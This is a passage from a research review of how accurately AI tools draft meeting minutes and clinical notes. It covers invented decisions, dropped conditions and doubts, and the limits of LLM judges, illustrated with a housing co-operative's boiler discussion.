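| The two annotators with each other | 0.79–0.84 |
| Judge and annotators, on completeness | 0.71–0.76 |
| Judge and annotators, on faithfulness and conciseness | 0.57–0.63 |

The judge was therefore usable but less reliable than a person, and weakest on qualities that depend on whether a fact belongs in the minutes at all. It also tended to be too lenient. When the two annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge had accepted a fact they rejected in 87–94% of cases. This leniency inflates scores, so Sood and colleagues conclude that theirs are upper bounds. The system they checked scored 0.89 for faithfulness on design meetings and 0.69 on municipal ones, but the true figures are probably lower.

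This method misses some failures even when the judge makes no mistakes. The earlier draft made of two true but misleading sentences about Northgate would score 100%. So would a draft that repeated a recognition error from the transcript, such as a clean asbestos survey.

Someone also has to decide what counts as support. A sentence-level judge in *Averaging Bias* (2026) is prompted to accept only what the source states directly or trivially implies, and to mark a sentence unfaithful when in doubt. The checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* accepts plausible interpretation. It was later tightened because a judge who read it literally could excuse too much, such as presenting one side of a speaker's mixed view as the whole of it. "Members favoured Northgate" would probably fail the first standard and might pass the second. Even with a more detailed list of error types, such as DIAL-SUMMER's,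 someone still has to decide which sentences contain an error.

### An audit of 565 medical notes

The best measurement of how much the standard can matter comes from AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinician's note. The task resembles minute-taking, although most consultations have few speakers and nobody votes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial scribes the same 142 consultations. Some were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, some were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40 themselves. The scribes produced 565 notes.

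Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then examined each of these separately, with instructions to reject the candidate if they could defend the note at all. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

After this, 618 findings remained, affecting 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0–35.6%). The scribes had no patient records to draw on, so they sometimes invented a name, a sex or a date that a clinic's own system might have supplied. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of affected notes to 24.8%.

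Several of the errors closely resemble errors in minutes. Notes from two products described physical examinations, even though the consultations took place by telephone. One note recorded a heart test as done when the doctor had only planned it, and another listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the doctor had offered a choice between them.

In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately took it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One scribe wrote "Thumb spica applied", and a second product made the same kind of error. Fox and colleagues could not fit this into their classification, which they based on published ones. The scribe recorded a withdrawn proposal as the final decision, which is different from inventing a treatment that no one mentioned. The equivalent in a meeting would be recording a motion as carried after its mover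 withdrew it. The audit can't show how common this is, because all eleven findings came from one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors.

Clinicians who reviewed samples without knowing the panel's verdicts upheld nearly all of the panel's findings. One of the researchers, a physician, upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the clinicians also judged all 13 of the sampled candidates that the panel had rated important and then rejected to be genuine errors. Either the panel was stricter than a doctor would be, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error. The clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items, so their reviews can't show which explanation is right.

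### One set of notes, several error rates

Fox and colleagues then measured how much the panel's strictness had affected the result. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again. They changed only the instruction and kept the model, evidence and settings the same.

Under the original instruction, the model had to refute a candidate "if at all defensible" and reject it when uncertain. Acceptable defences included paraphrase, normal documentation conventions, justified clinical inference and lack of clinical importance. Under the new instruction, the model had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable.

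| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The strict instruction required the reviewer to have more proof of an error than the lenient one did, so the lenient instruction makes the scribes look worse. It raised the share of candidate errors upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%, and all 902 verdicts that changed went from rejected to upheld. Switching to a different model under the strict instruction also doubled the share of notes with an error. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to Claude's verdicts made almost no difference.

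It would therefore have been honest to report that about a quarter of these notes had an error, or that nearly all of them did. Neither is the true rate, because no independent answer key exists. Better models alone won't remove the problem, since the same model produced both the lowest and the highest figures.

The same thing could easily happen with minutes. A reviewer told to defend the boiler draft if possible might accept "The board approved Northgate's quote" as a fair inference from the chair's remark, while a reviewer who asked whether the secretary should correct the sentence would flag it. If a vendor reports that 5% of its minutes contain an error, the figure means little unless the vendor also publishes the instruction and says who or what applied it and which errors it looked for.

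Under the strict instruction, the panel also rejected some kinds of candidate error more often than others. It upheld 32.2% of candidates that concerned a wrong dose or measurement, which a reviewer can check by comparing two numbers. It upheld only 4.5% of those where a scribe had written a plan or possibility as done or definite, the lowest share of any category. These are the closest medical equivalent of invented decisions. A strict audit of minutes might therefore report very few invented decisions mainly because someone can nearly always argue that the group had more or less agreed.

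The error rate also depends on the unit counted. Merging repeats reduces the audit's 618 findings to roughly 265 distinct errors, which occur in 177 notes. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which a vendor's researchers and 50 doctors found invented content in 1.47% of note sentences. If such errors fell independently, about 36% of thirty-sentence notes would contain at least one, so that rate isn't necessarily better than 31.3% of notes. A board adopts its minutes as a whole, so the rate per set of minutes is more useful.

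Comparing products without relying on the absolute numbers works only if the same reviewer applies the same standard to all of them, and sometimes not even then. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidates that reviewers upheld was about four and a half times as large for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, it was 1.2 times as large, and two of the products swapped places in the ranking.

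Fox and colleagues sell evaluation software, so they have a commercial interest in showing that evaluation is difficult. However, they published their prompts and findings and did not use their own products to produce the results. They ran the panel only once, and they don't know how many errors the initial search missed. They also had no human-written notes from the same consultations, so the audit can't show whether the scribes were worse than doctors.

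### Judges that overlook what is missing

Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in the audit, but between 54% and 86% in three earlier studies with human reviewers. Part of the gap arose because the panel upheld omissions at a quarter of the rate it upheld fabrications. The companion study by Fox and colleagues suggests that automatic judges also have particular trouble noticing omissions.

One study used pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one planted error. In 293 pairs, one note omitted a fact established in the consultation, and in 202, one note contained added or altered content. The study tested eight simple judge designs, which varied in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it was asked once or eight times. With ties counted as half, so that chance is 50%, the judges rated the flawed note below the correct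 one 79–94% of the time for added or altered content, but 50–63% of the time for omissions.

Real minutes don't come with a correct version for comparison, so a judge has to assess a single document. The best of the designs that gave a score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of notes without one, which makes its warnings almost worthless. Neither rewording the prompt nor optimising it with software produced a usable detector. These judges ran without extended reasoning. A Gemini model whose reasoning could not be switched off did better on single notes, catching about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, but it was still much better at detecting additions than omissions.

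Fox and colleagues explain this by pointing out that an omission leaves no text to examine. A judge that checks the boiler draft for unsupported claims can find Tom's imaginary deadline, but nothing in the draft would lead it to Lena's objection. It helped to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. That list would include "Lena objected to the cost and asked the board to note it", and the judge would find it missing from the draft. Scoring a summary speaker by speaker applies the same method to a list of people.

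One version of this method, which made the list and the checks in separate steps, caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. A single long prompt that gave the model room to reason caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The single prompt does better but still misses most notes with omissions, and both methods needed recalibrating before they worked on notes from real products. The study did not test either method on meetings, where the list would be longer and people would disagree more about what belongs on it.

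Both methods also missed facts that had been dropped from one part of a note but remained in another. Checks on minutes that record discussion could miss omissions in the same way. If Priya's condition appears in the discussion paragraph but not in the resolution, a checker that searches the whole document will mark it as present, even though a contractor who reads only the resolution will see an unconditional approval.

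## How often do AI drafts record decisions that nobody made?

No published study seems to have measured how often current tools record decisions that nobody made. Researchers have measured how well software finds decisions in a transcript, how often summaries contain something the conversation doesn't support, and how often action items name the wrong person. Their results show that AI drafts sometimes record ideas as decisions, but not what share of the decisions in ordinary minutes are false. That share is hard to measure partly because people who study the same meeting often disagree about where the group decided anything.

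### What a decision sounds like

People rarely state a whole decision in one sentence. *Modelling and Detecting Decisions in Multi-party Dialogue* (Fernández, Frampton and colleagues, 2008) divides decision-making talk into raising an issue, proposing a resolution, and agreeing to it. A participant may also restate the resolution to sum up. Later researchers have drawn on this scheme. In the paper's example, from an AMI meeting, a design team considers running its product on kinetic energy alone.

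| Part | The design team | The boiler board |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | "Are we going to have a backup?" | Northgate's quote |
| Proposal | "just go for the kinetic energy" | Nobody moves to accept the quote |
| Restatement | "Okay, fully kinetic energy" | "Sounds like we're going with Northgate, then" |
| Agreement | "Yeah", "Good" | None: Priya attaches a condition and Lena objects |

The chair's remark sounds like a restatement of a decision, although the group had not agreed to any proposal. A program that processes sentences one at a time is likely to mark it as a decision, because "we're going with" is a common way to sum one up. To reject it, the program has to detect that nobody agreed. Every decision discussion that Fernández and colleagues marked in their 17 meetings contained an issue, a proposal and some agreement, so the boiler discussion would not have qualified. Their scheme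 would have left Priya's and Lena's replies unlabelled because it had no label for disagreement, although the researchers suggested adding one later.

A design team can settle a question with a few "yeahs", but a board that decides by vote can't. If Tom and the fifth member had both said "Yeah" to the chair, the discussion would have fitted the scheme better, but software would still have needed to look for a motion and a vote.

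Decision talk is also rare. Fernández and colleagues labelled about 40 of the roughly 920 utterances per meeting (4.3%) as decision-related, and almost half of those 40 were expressions of agreement. When two of the researchers independently labelled the same two meetings, their kappa ranged from 0.63 to 0.73 and was lowest for expressions of agreement. "Okay" can mean "I accept that" or merely "I heard you", and a transcript often doesn't show which.

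Hsueh and Moore had earlier labelled the same 17 meetings using a different definition, marking utterances that supported a decision listed in a written summary of the meeting. Only 12% of the utterances that Fernández and colleagues marked were also in Hsueh and Moore's set, and the kappa between the two sets was negative, which means agreement was worse than chance. Much of the gap comes from the definitions, since a reply like "Yeah" rarely corresponds to anything in a summary. But Fernández and colleagues report that the two teams also sometimes disagreed about where the decisions took place. The number of invented decisions a test finds therefore depends on whose list of real decisions it uses.

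### Early detectors

Fernández and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each part of a decision, then another that looked for places where the parts occurred together. They divided each meeting into 30-second windows and checked which ones contained decision talk. The system found 88% of those windows (recall), but more than half of the windows it flagged were false alarms (43% precision). Its F1 was 0.58. The classifier for agreement reduced the share of false alarms. Without it, precision fell to 36%, close to the 34% of a simpler system that treated all decision talk alike.

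After software finds the part of a meeting where a decision was discussed, it still has to summarize what was decided. In *Summarizing Decisions in Spoken Meetings*, Wang and Cardie (2011) studied this second step by giving their system the decision-related utterances and having it work out which ones belonged together. This is difficult because a group may discuss several decisions at once. In their example, a team designing a remote control discusses four decisions more or less at the same time, so remarks about a spinning wheel and a screen are scattered among remarks about rubber buttons and vegetable colours.

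Using the longest utterance in each group as the summary gave a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.35 when people had grouped the utterances correctly, and at most 0.22 when software did the grouping. Even the full text of the right utterances would have scored only 0.53, because people write up decisions in different words from the ones they speak. Bad grouping could also create a false decision out of real remarks. If the boiler board had discussed the roof at the same time and agreed to repair it, a system might attach that agreement to Northgate's quote.

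*Meeting Decision Tracker* (Inoue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) combined both steps in a prototype for Japanese business meetings. One model picked out decision utterances, which made up 6% of the data, and another rewrote each as a self-contained item. The detector found 55% of these utterances, and 48% of what it flagged was correct, for an F1 of 0.51. That score isn't comparable with the 0.58 from 2008, which was measured on 30-second windows instead of single utterances. Inoue and colleagues also defined decisions loosely. Their annotators looked for expressions such as "I decided to..." and "I have to...", and the second may only show that one person has a job to do.

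Rewriting made 68.5% of the items more informative, but 10.8% lost some or all of their meaning. Even a rewrite that appears to work can lose information. In the paper's demonstration, a speaker wonders whether to trust a figure and says "we'll check on the number of containers to be replaced". In the finished item, the number "should be confirmed" once certain prerequisites arrive. This omits the speaker's doubt and the "we" that showed who would do the checking.

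More than half of what these two detectors flagged was wrong. That is the closest figure in this research to a rate of false decisions, but it comes from systems that nobody would choose today. Current language models can follow a whole discussion, so they should make fewer of these mistakes, though the newer tests measure something slightly different.

### Tests of recent models

Software teams keep architecture decision records, short documents that set out a technical decision, its context, the options considered and the consequences. They resemble minutes with a required heading for the decision. In *GADR* (2026), da Silva and Gama used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write such records from transcripts of five real meetings, four held by student teams and one by senior researchers. The system extracted candidate decisions, reviewed and revised the list, looked up background material and wrote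 the records.

Four experienced architects read the transcripts and listed 23 decisions. The system produced 17 records, which together covered about 18 of those decisions. Some records were wrong about whether the team had decided something. One presented an approach to structuring an online game as settled when the team had only discussed it tentatively. Another listed the cloud service Lambda as a rejected alternative, although the team had not clearly rejected it. A participant also pointed out that their team had discussed a Python script only as a possibility.

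Da Silva and Gama don't report how many of the 17 records had this fault, so their study shows that a capable recent model makes the error but not how often. The architects' list was also an imperfect standard, because for two meetings the expert missed decisions that the system found and the transcripts supported.

The self-criticism step probably did little to prevent the error. It checked for overlapping decisions, fragments, missing decisions, procedural noise and duplicates, but not for whether the team had adopted the idea. Da Silva and Gama recommend that future versions show each decision's status so that people can correct it.

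The background material caused a different kind of invention. In the record for the online game, the software wrote that the system should support "5000+ Daily Active Users", a figure nobody had mentioned. The researchers traced it to a decision record from an unrelated project, which the software had retrieved because it seemed relevant. Another record included "93% industry adoption", which was also absent from the transcript. Meeting assistants that search a company's files could make the same mistake, for example by putting last year's budget limit into this year's decision.

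*OSynth* tests action items on a much larger scale but uses simulated meetings. Its creators work for Otter.ai, which sells a meeting assistant. They had a language model invent 160 organisations, with staff, projects, tasks and emails, and then write and voice those organisations' meetings. They ran two sets of current models on 238 of these meetings and checked whether each action item named the right person.

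| What the software received | OpenAI models, assignee score | Google models, assignee score |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting's audio | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Audio and its own notes on earlier meetings | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| All of that, plus voice samples, staff lists, emails and slides | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The columns are not comparable with each other, because the researchers gave the OpenAI models partial credit for a nearly correct name but required an exact match from Google's models. Within each column, the improvement is large. In one case, the OpenAI models assigned a task to "Bevan" from the audio alone and to "Devin" after seeing notes on earlier meetings. They named the right person, Devon Ashby, only when they had the full set of materials. Earlier notes hardly helped, presumably because they contained the software's own mistakes.

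Even with every advantage, both sets of models lost about a third of the available marks. Some of the errors may be harmless, such as a slightly misspelled surname. But the score covers only who received a task, not whether anybody had taken it on, which matters more for minutes. The action item in the boiler draft would be false even if Tom's name were spelled correctly.

### How often summaries contain unsupported content

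More research exists on unsupported content in general. Invented decisions are one part of it, along with wrong dates, garbled explanations and made-up background.

*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on summarising the discussion of particular topics in short excerpts from 50 city council meetings. Professional linguistic annotators checked each sentence against the transcript. When the topic was central to the discussion, 4.4% of sentences by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best of the five, contained an error, and 10.9% of its summaries had at least one. When the discussion only touched on the topic, both figures roughly doubled.

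The increase matters for minutes because asking a model to cover a topic the council barely discussed is much like asking it to fill in a "Decisions" heading when the group decided almost nothing. The four smaller open models tended to add their own background knowledge. GPT-3.5 more often wrote about other topics, or occasionally said, correctly, that the council had not discussed the subject.

Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), in *What's Wrong?*, had people mark nine kinds of error in 200 summaries of academic meetings, parliamentary sessions and staged business meetings. They found that 62% of the summaries contained a hallucination, meaning that they misrepresented the transcript or added to it. The researchers chose some older models because they make severe mistakes, and added 31 error-free summaries as controls, so the 62% doesn't show how often hallucinations normally occur.

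*DIAL-SUMMER*, published in February 2026, is the newest of these studies and reports the highest figure. Annotators found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of 192 summaries. An older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the summaries from written exchanges between one person and an AI assistant, not from meetings. Each exchange had between 4 and 20 turns.

| Study | Conversations | Models | Summaries with at least one error |
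|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Council meetings, main topics | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | Council meetings, marginal topics | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Council meetings, main topics | Four smaller open models | 31.5–41.3% |
| Tang and colleagues | Council meetings, marginal topics | Four smaller open models | 44.8–58.0% |
| Kirstein and colleagues | Business, academic and parliamentary meetings | Five older models | 62.0%, in a constructed sample |
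| *DIAL-SUMMER* | One person and an AI assistant | Llama 3.3 70B | 70.3% |

The results in this table are more likely due to annotators looking for more kinds of error than to models getting worse. Llama 3.3 is a stronger model than GPT-3.5, and a two-person written chat should be easier to summarise than a council meeting. The *DIAL-SUMMER* scheme has ten kinds of error. Five concern speakers and turns, such as presenting turns in the wrong order or crediting the wrong speaker, and five concern what someone said within a turn. Eight of the ten can involve saying something wrong, and seven of those, including presenting turns in the wrong order, count as hallucinations. Most individual kinds of hallucination appeared in only about 15–30% of summaries.

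A few of the categories would help distinguish the errors in the boiler draft. "Changed meaning" covers exaggeration and questions that the summary turns into statements, so it fits "The board approved Northgate's quote". "Extrinsic conversation" means reporting that someone said something they did not, as in "Tom will sign the contract by Friday". "Extrinsic context" would apply if the draft explained that the board wanted a new boiler before winter when nobody had said so.

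The eighth kind is "viewpoint distortion", where the summary presents a speaker's claim as fact. It occurred in 20.8% of summaries, but the researchers leave it out of the hallucination count. They consider it acceptable when little is at stake. It usually isn't acceptable in minutes, because a contractor would take "The survey is clean" as a much stronger assurance than "Priya said the survey is clean".

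Added content clustered at the end of the summaries, where the model tended to finish with its own comment. Minutes often end with decisions and next steps, so an extra sentence there could be especially harmful. Nobody has checked whether the pattern holds for meetings, and a template with fixed headings might move the additions elsewhere.

### Whether software can find these errors

The two most detailed sets of human annotations suggest that LLM judges are weakest at tasks close to spotting false decisions. If a judge could spot them reliably, researchers could easily measure how often they occur by running it over thousands of meetings.

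Kirstein and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 Turbo could find errors in their 200 summaries. It did best when a separate copy of the model looked for each kind of error, with an average accuracy close to 90%. For hallucinations, its accuracy was only 72–74%, compared with 62% for always answering "yes". On the 169 summaries known to contain some error, the model scored 75–76%, barely better than the 73% for always answering "yes". It sometimes confused hallucinations with other faults, such as omissions.

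*DIAL-SUMMER* tested four newer judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on deciding whether a summary contained any hallucination. With the full list of error types in the prompt, they scored between 61% and 68% on balanced accuracy. This measure averages the share of faulty summaries a judge catches and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%.

| Kind of error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
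|---|---|---|
| Outside explanation added | 73% | 73% |
| Wrong speaker | 71% | 73% |
| Statement nobody made | 63% | 65% |
| Changed meaning | 55% | 52% |

The bottom row matters most for invented decisions, and the result there is close to guessing. The two open models in the test did no better, at 52% and 48%. The researchers suspect that the judges tolerate changes of meaning more than the annotators did. In the strict medical audit by Fox and colleagues, the judges similarly rejected most complaints that a scribe had recorded a possibility as definite. A judge that counts "we're going with Northgate" as close enough to an approval will miss the false decision every time, and running it on more meetings won't correct the error.

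### The forms an invented decision takes

"Invented decision" covers several mistakes that arise in different ways. The examples below are variations on the boiler discussion.

| Form | What happens at the meeting | What the draft records | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal recorded as adopted | The chair leans towards Northgate | The board approved the quote | Examples from real meetings; no count |
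| Withdrawn idea recorded as live | Tom suggests getting a second quote, then says "Actually, leave it" | The board will get a second quote | Examples from medical notes only |
| Offer recorded as a commitment | Tom says "I could ring Northgate if that helps", and nobody answers | Tom will ring Northgate | Similar cases in medical notes; no count for meetings |
| Invented owner | Nobody takes on the contract | Tom will sign it | Wrong names counted in simulated meetings; tasks nobody accepted not counted |
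| Invented deadline | Nobody mentions a date | By Friday | No count |

The most common decision that nobody made is probably a proposal recorded as adopted, although the evidence for that is thin. This is the form da Silva and Gama describe in their real meetings, and it takes only a small change of wording. Tang and colleagues have a related category for errors of tense and modality, such as confusing "could", "must" and "has". In one of their examples, a judge's ruling could allow students to graduate, but the summary stated that the judge had allowed it. Their category covers every kind of statement, so it doesn't count decisions separately.

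Withdrawn ideas need a different check, because the software may correctly identify a proposal, and even some agreement with it, but miss a retraction several minutes later. The only documented cases here are from the consultation in which two AI scribes recorded a splint that the clinician had proposed and immediately withdrawn. People in meetings have far more time to change their minds, and they often do so less clearly than that clinician did.

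If Tom says "I could ring Northgate", his offer becomes a task only if the others accept it or he then says he will do it. The closest count for meetings comes from Barali and Paudel's experiment on forced list lengths, in which models padded lists of next steps with other material from the discussion. Barali and Paudel didn't count offers separately from suggestions or passing remarks.

Invented owners and deadlines are often attached to a real task, which makes them harder to notice. If the board agreed that someone should ring Northgate but didn't choose a person or a date, "Tom will ring Northgate by Friday" is partly true. Checking only whether the meeting mentioned a phone call would miss the invented details, so the name and the date need separate checks.

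### Extracting facts before writing

One way to reduce invention is to make the software collect its facts before it composes any sentences. FRAME, the pipeline in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, does this in four stages:

1. A language model extracts facts from the transcript. Each consists of one claim and the context a reader needs to understand it. A judge then checks the facts against the transcript.
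2. The model labels each fact as a decision, action item, insight or context, scores its importance and merges duplicates. On average, 40% of the facts survive.
3. The surviving facts become an outline, with decisions as major points.
4. The model writes the summary from the outline and may use only the extracted facts. A reviewing step sends the draft back if it finds too many errors.

The researchers tested FRAME with GPT-4o on 50 real and 50 simulated meetings, and compared it with GPT-4o summarising each transcript in one go. They scored the results with MESA, the GPT-4o-based evaluator, where higher scores mean worse errors. With FRAME, the median hallucination score fell from 3 to 1 on the real meetings and from 4 to 1 on the simulated ones. Omission scores fell by the same amounts, so FRAME did not reduce hallucinations simply by leaving more out.

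Keeping the stages separate seems to reduce hallucination. When the researchers had the model extract facts and score their importance in one step, the hallucination score rose to 5, the worst possible. The fact-checking step made no measurable difference with GPT-4o, since only 8 of 150 facts needed revising, though it may help weaker models.

These are large improvements, but an automatic judge measured them, and MESA's hallucination scores match human judgement only loosely. Some human ratings also favour FRAME. Five people rated summaries from a version of FRAME that tailors its output to a particular reader, using 20 transcripts. They gave it a median of 2 for factual errors, compared with 2.5 and 3.5 for two simpler ways of tailoring a summary. None of these scores measures false decisions separately from other unsupported content.

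FRAME's design could prevent some invented decisions and cause others. Its prompt instructs the model to leave out hedged statements such as "Maybe we should...", which would keep many floated ideas out of the minutes. It also excludes fillers such as "OK" and "Mm-hmm", but these are sometimes the only evidence that anyone agreed, and Fernández and colleagues' detector made more false alarms without them. The model that extracts facts receives the fillers in the transcript, but the later stages work from a list of facts without them.

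Another gap is that the labels cover decisions, action items, insights and context, but not proposals or open questions. If the chair's remark is extracted as "The board is going with Northgate", the best-fitting label is "decision". That label gives it a high importance score and a place in the outline, and the writing stage will then faithfully report it as a decision. Adding labels for proposals, withdrawn ideas and unresolved questions would be simple and easy to test.

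### What nobody has counted

We don't know what share of the decisions in AI-drafted minutes the group did not make under its own rules, or how many sets of minutes contain at least one such decision. Shinde and colleagues didn't score decisions in AutoMin, and none of the research on detecting decisions tests whether software can tell a consensus from a valid vote.

Most of the material for such a study already exists. City councils hold recorded votes, so researchers could compare AI-drafted minutes of a council meeting with the official result of each motion. Simulated organisations like those in *OSynth* would work too, because their creators specify in advance which decisions each meeting reaches and which tasks remain open. Either test should include plenty of meetings that end without a decision, since a detector that always finds a decision would look accurate if every meeting had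 one.

Even a weak system should get most council votes right, because a clerk calls the vote and someone announces the result. Boards, committees and project teams that decide by informal agreement are harder, and the transcript alone may not show what they decided. Researchers would have to ask the participants separately, soon after the meeting and before anyone had seen the draft. Some would probably disagree with each other, and the study should report how often, because software can't be expected to record a decision more clearly than the group made it.

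## What happens to conditions, doubts and objections?

Draft minutes can report a real decision and still mislead readers if they drop the conditions, doubts or objections the group attached to it. Tests on medical records, scientific papers and other texts show that language models often drop such qualifications when they summarise, usually by making a statement firmer or broader than the original. Hardly anyone has measured this in summaries of meetings.

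### Four kinds of caveat

Suppose the housing co-operative's board returns to the boiler a month later and this time holds a vote. It accepts Northgate's quote by four votes to one, with Lena voting against. The approval depends on a clean asbestos survey and lapses on 31 March. Tom says he might be able to let the engineers in. The AI draft reads: "The board approved Northgate's quote. Tom will let the engineers in." The board did approve the quote, but the draft omits the survey condition, the expiry date and Lena's vote, and it turns Tom's "might" into a commitment.

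| Kind of caveat | What the draft lost | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "if the asbestos survey is clean" | The chair may sign before anyone has seen the survey |
| Uncertainty | Tom only "might" be able to come | Tom has a duty he didn't accept, and nobody arranges a substitute |
| Limit of scope or time | The approval lapses on 31 March | The chair may sign in April, perhaps at a new price |
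| Objection or abstention | Lena voted against | Lena appears to have agreed |

The first three losses change what people may or must do about the boiler. Losing Lena's vote changes only her own position, because the majority binds the board either way. Under a law like Florida's, which presumes that directors who were present agreed to a decision, she would need other evidence that she had voted against the quote.

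A draft can handle one kind of caveat well and another badly, so the checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* tests separately whether a summary preserves the certainty of what people said and whether it preserves "negations, conditions, qualifiers, and exceptions". "The board approved Northgate's quote" would pass the first test, since the board did make a firm decision, but fail the second.

### Conditions

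The closest test of whether an "only if" gets lost involves software that stores condensed notes of past conversations for AI assistants. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems on short made-up essays, each containing a conditional rule. In one essay, a character named Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. A language model then used the stored notes to answer whether Sylas would draw a map after meditating. If the notes recorded only that he draws maps, the model was likely to answer yes.

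A harder version of the test spread each rule over three sentences with other material in between. All four systems tended to change the rule or drop details. In one essay, a character named Thorne starts building clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored notes mentioned the automatons and a motivation chart but not the threshold. When asked about a day when Thorne's motivation was 5 out of 10, the model answered "Probably not" and added that he might tinker, although the correct answer under the rule was a definite no. Using a stronger model in the memory systems didn't improve their results.

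People in meetings split up conditions in the same way. Priya's original remark, "Only if the asbestos survey is clean", doesn't mention Northgate or the boiler, so it can't be understood without the chair's remark before it. Minute-writing software has one advantage over a memory system, which has to condense a text without knowing what anyone will ask about it later. The software can be designed to look for decisions and whatever qualifies them.

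### Doubts

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) measured how well three models preserve a doctor's uncertainty. From 1,200 hospital documents, they extracted 9,184 medical findings, each with the words that show how certain the doctor was, as in "possible pneumonia". They sorted these into five levels: definitely absent, probable, possible, undetermined, and merely something to check. The models then summarised each document for a clinician taking over the patient's care. Like minutes, these summaries are short accounts that other people act on.

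The researchers counted how many findings reached the summary and, of those, how many kept their original level of certainty and how many lost their qualifying words and became definite statements. In each cell below, the first figure is for a plain prompt and the second is for a prompt that also told the model to preserve uncertain statements and add nothing of its own.

| Model | Findings kept | Of those, same certainty as the source | Of those, turned into definite statements |
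|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% → 68% | 43% → 63% | 42% → 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% → 62% | 46% → 63% | 38% → 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% → 59% | 44% → 56% | 38% → 29% |

Multiplying the first two columns shows that with the plain prompt, less than a quarter of the pairs reached the summary with their certainty intact. This figure overstates the problem, because a good summary leaves some findings out. But when the models changed the certainty of a finding they kept, they usually made it sound more certain. They made only about 2% of the kept findings more doubtful than the source.

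The models may recognise doubt better than they preserve it. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right level for 78% of 500 pairs. This suggests that much of the loss happens because models drop words like "possible" to keep the text short.

The losses in the table include more than lost hedges. About a third of the pairs are firm negatives such as "no evidence of", and two of the researchers found that 82% of a sample of the extracted pairs were correct. Doctors also use a fairly standard vocabulary for doubt, while people in meetings are more likely to say "I don't know, it feels a bit steep", which software may not recognise as a reservation about the price.

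One study suggests that summaries are especially likely to lose this informal kind of doubt. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, used a small, older model to summarise the transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. Conversational hedges, the Japanese equivalents of "kind of" and "I wonder", fell by about four fifths as a share of all words, while formal hedges, such as "in some cases", became slightly more common. The summaries read more like an explanatory article and less like someone talking, but they were not simply more assertive, because words expressing certainty also became rarer.

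The change of style may have affected how believable the videos seemed. Wake and colleagues had another model judge which videos were misleading. It wrongly accepted 1 of the 64 misleading videos when given full transcripts and 32 when given summaries. The study can't show how much of this difference was due to the missing hedges, because the summaries also contained less emotional and social language. Many of the lost hedges were probably verbal habits that no minute-taker would write down. But if Lena said "I'm kind of worried about the cost", she would be objecting in the same conversational style.

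### Limits of scope and time

In a study of scientific papers, summaries often dropped the limits on a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion, all of which could happen in minutes:

- A claim about particular people becomes a claim about everyone of that kind. "The three residents who replied were happy with Northgate" becomes "Residents are happy with Northgate."
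- A past result becomes a present fact. "The boiler failed twice last winter" becomes "The boiler fails in winter."
- A description becomes a recommendation. "Northgate's was the lowest quote" becomes "The board should choose Northgate."

With a plain prompt, 14% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries of 100 medical abstracts introduced a broader claim than the abstract made, compared with 48% for ChatGPT-4o and 71% for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 full articles with summaries written by experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The medical studies of lost doubt had no expert-written summaries for comparison.

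These rates probably don't apply to minutes. Peters and Chin-Yee counted every shift from past to present tense, including harmless ones, and minutes are normally in the past tense. The models they tested also date from March 2025 or earlier. The comparison with experts is more relevant, because it suggests that someone who knows the subject can shorten a text without widening its claims.

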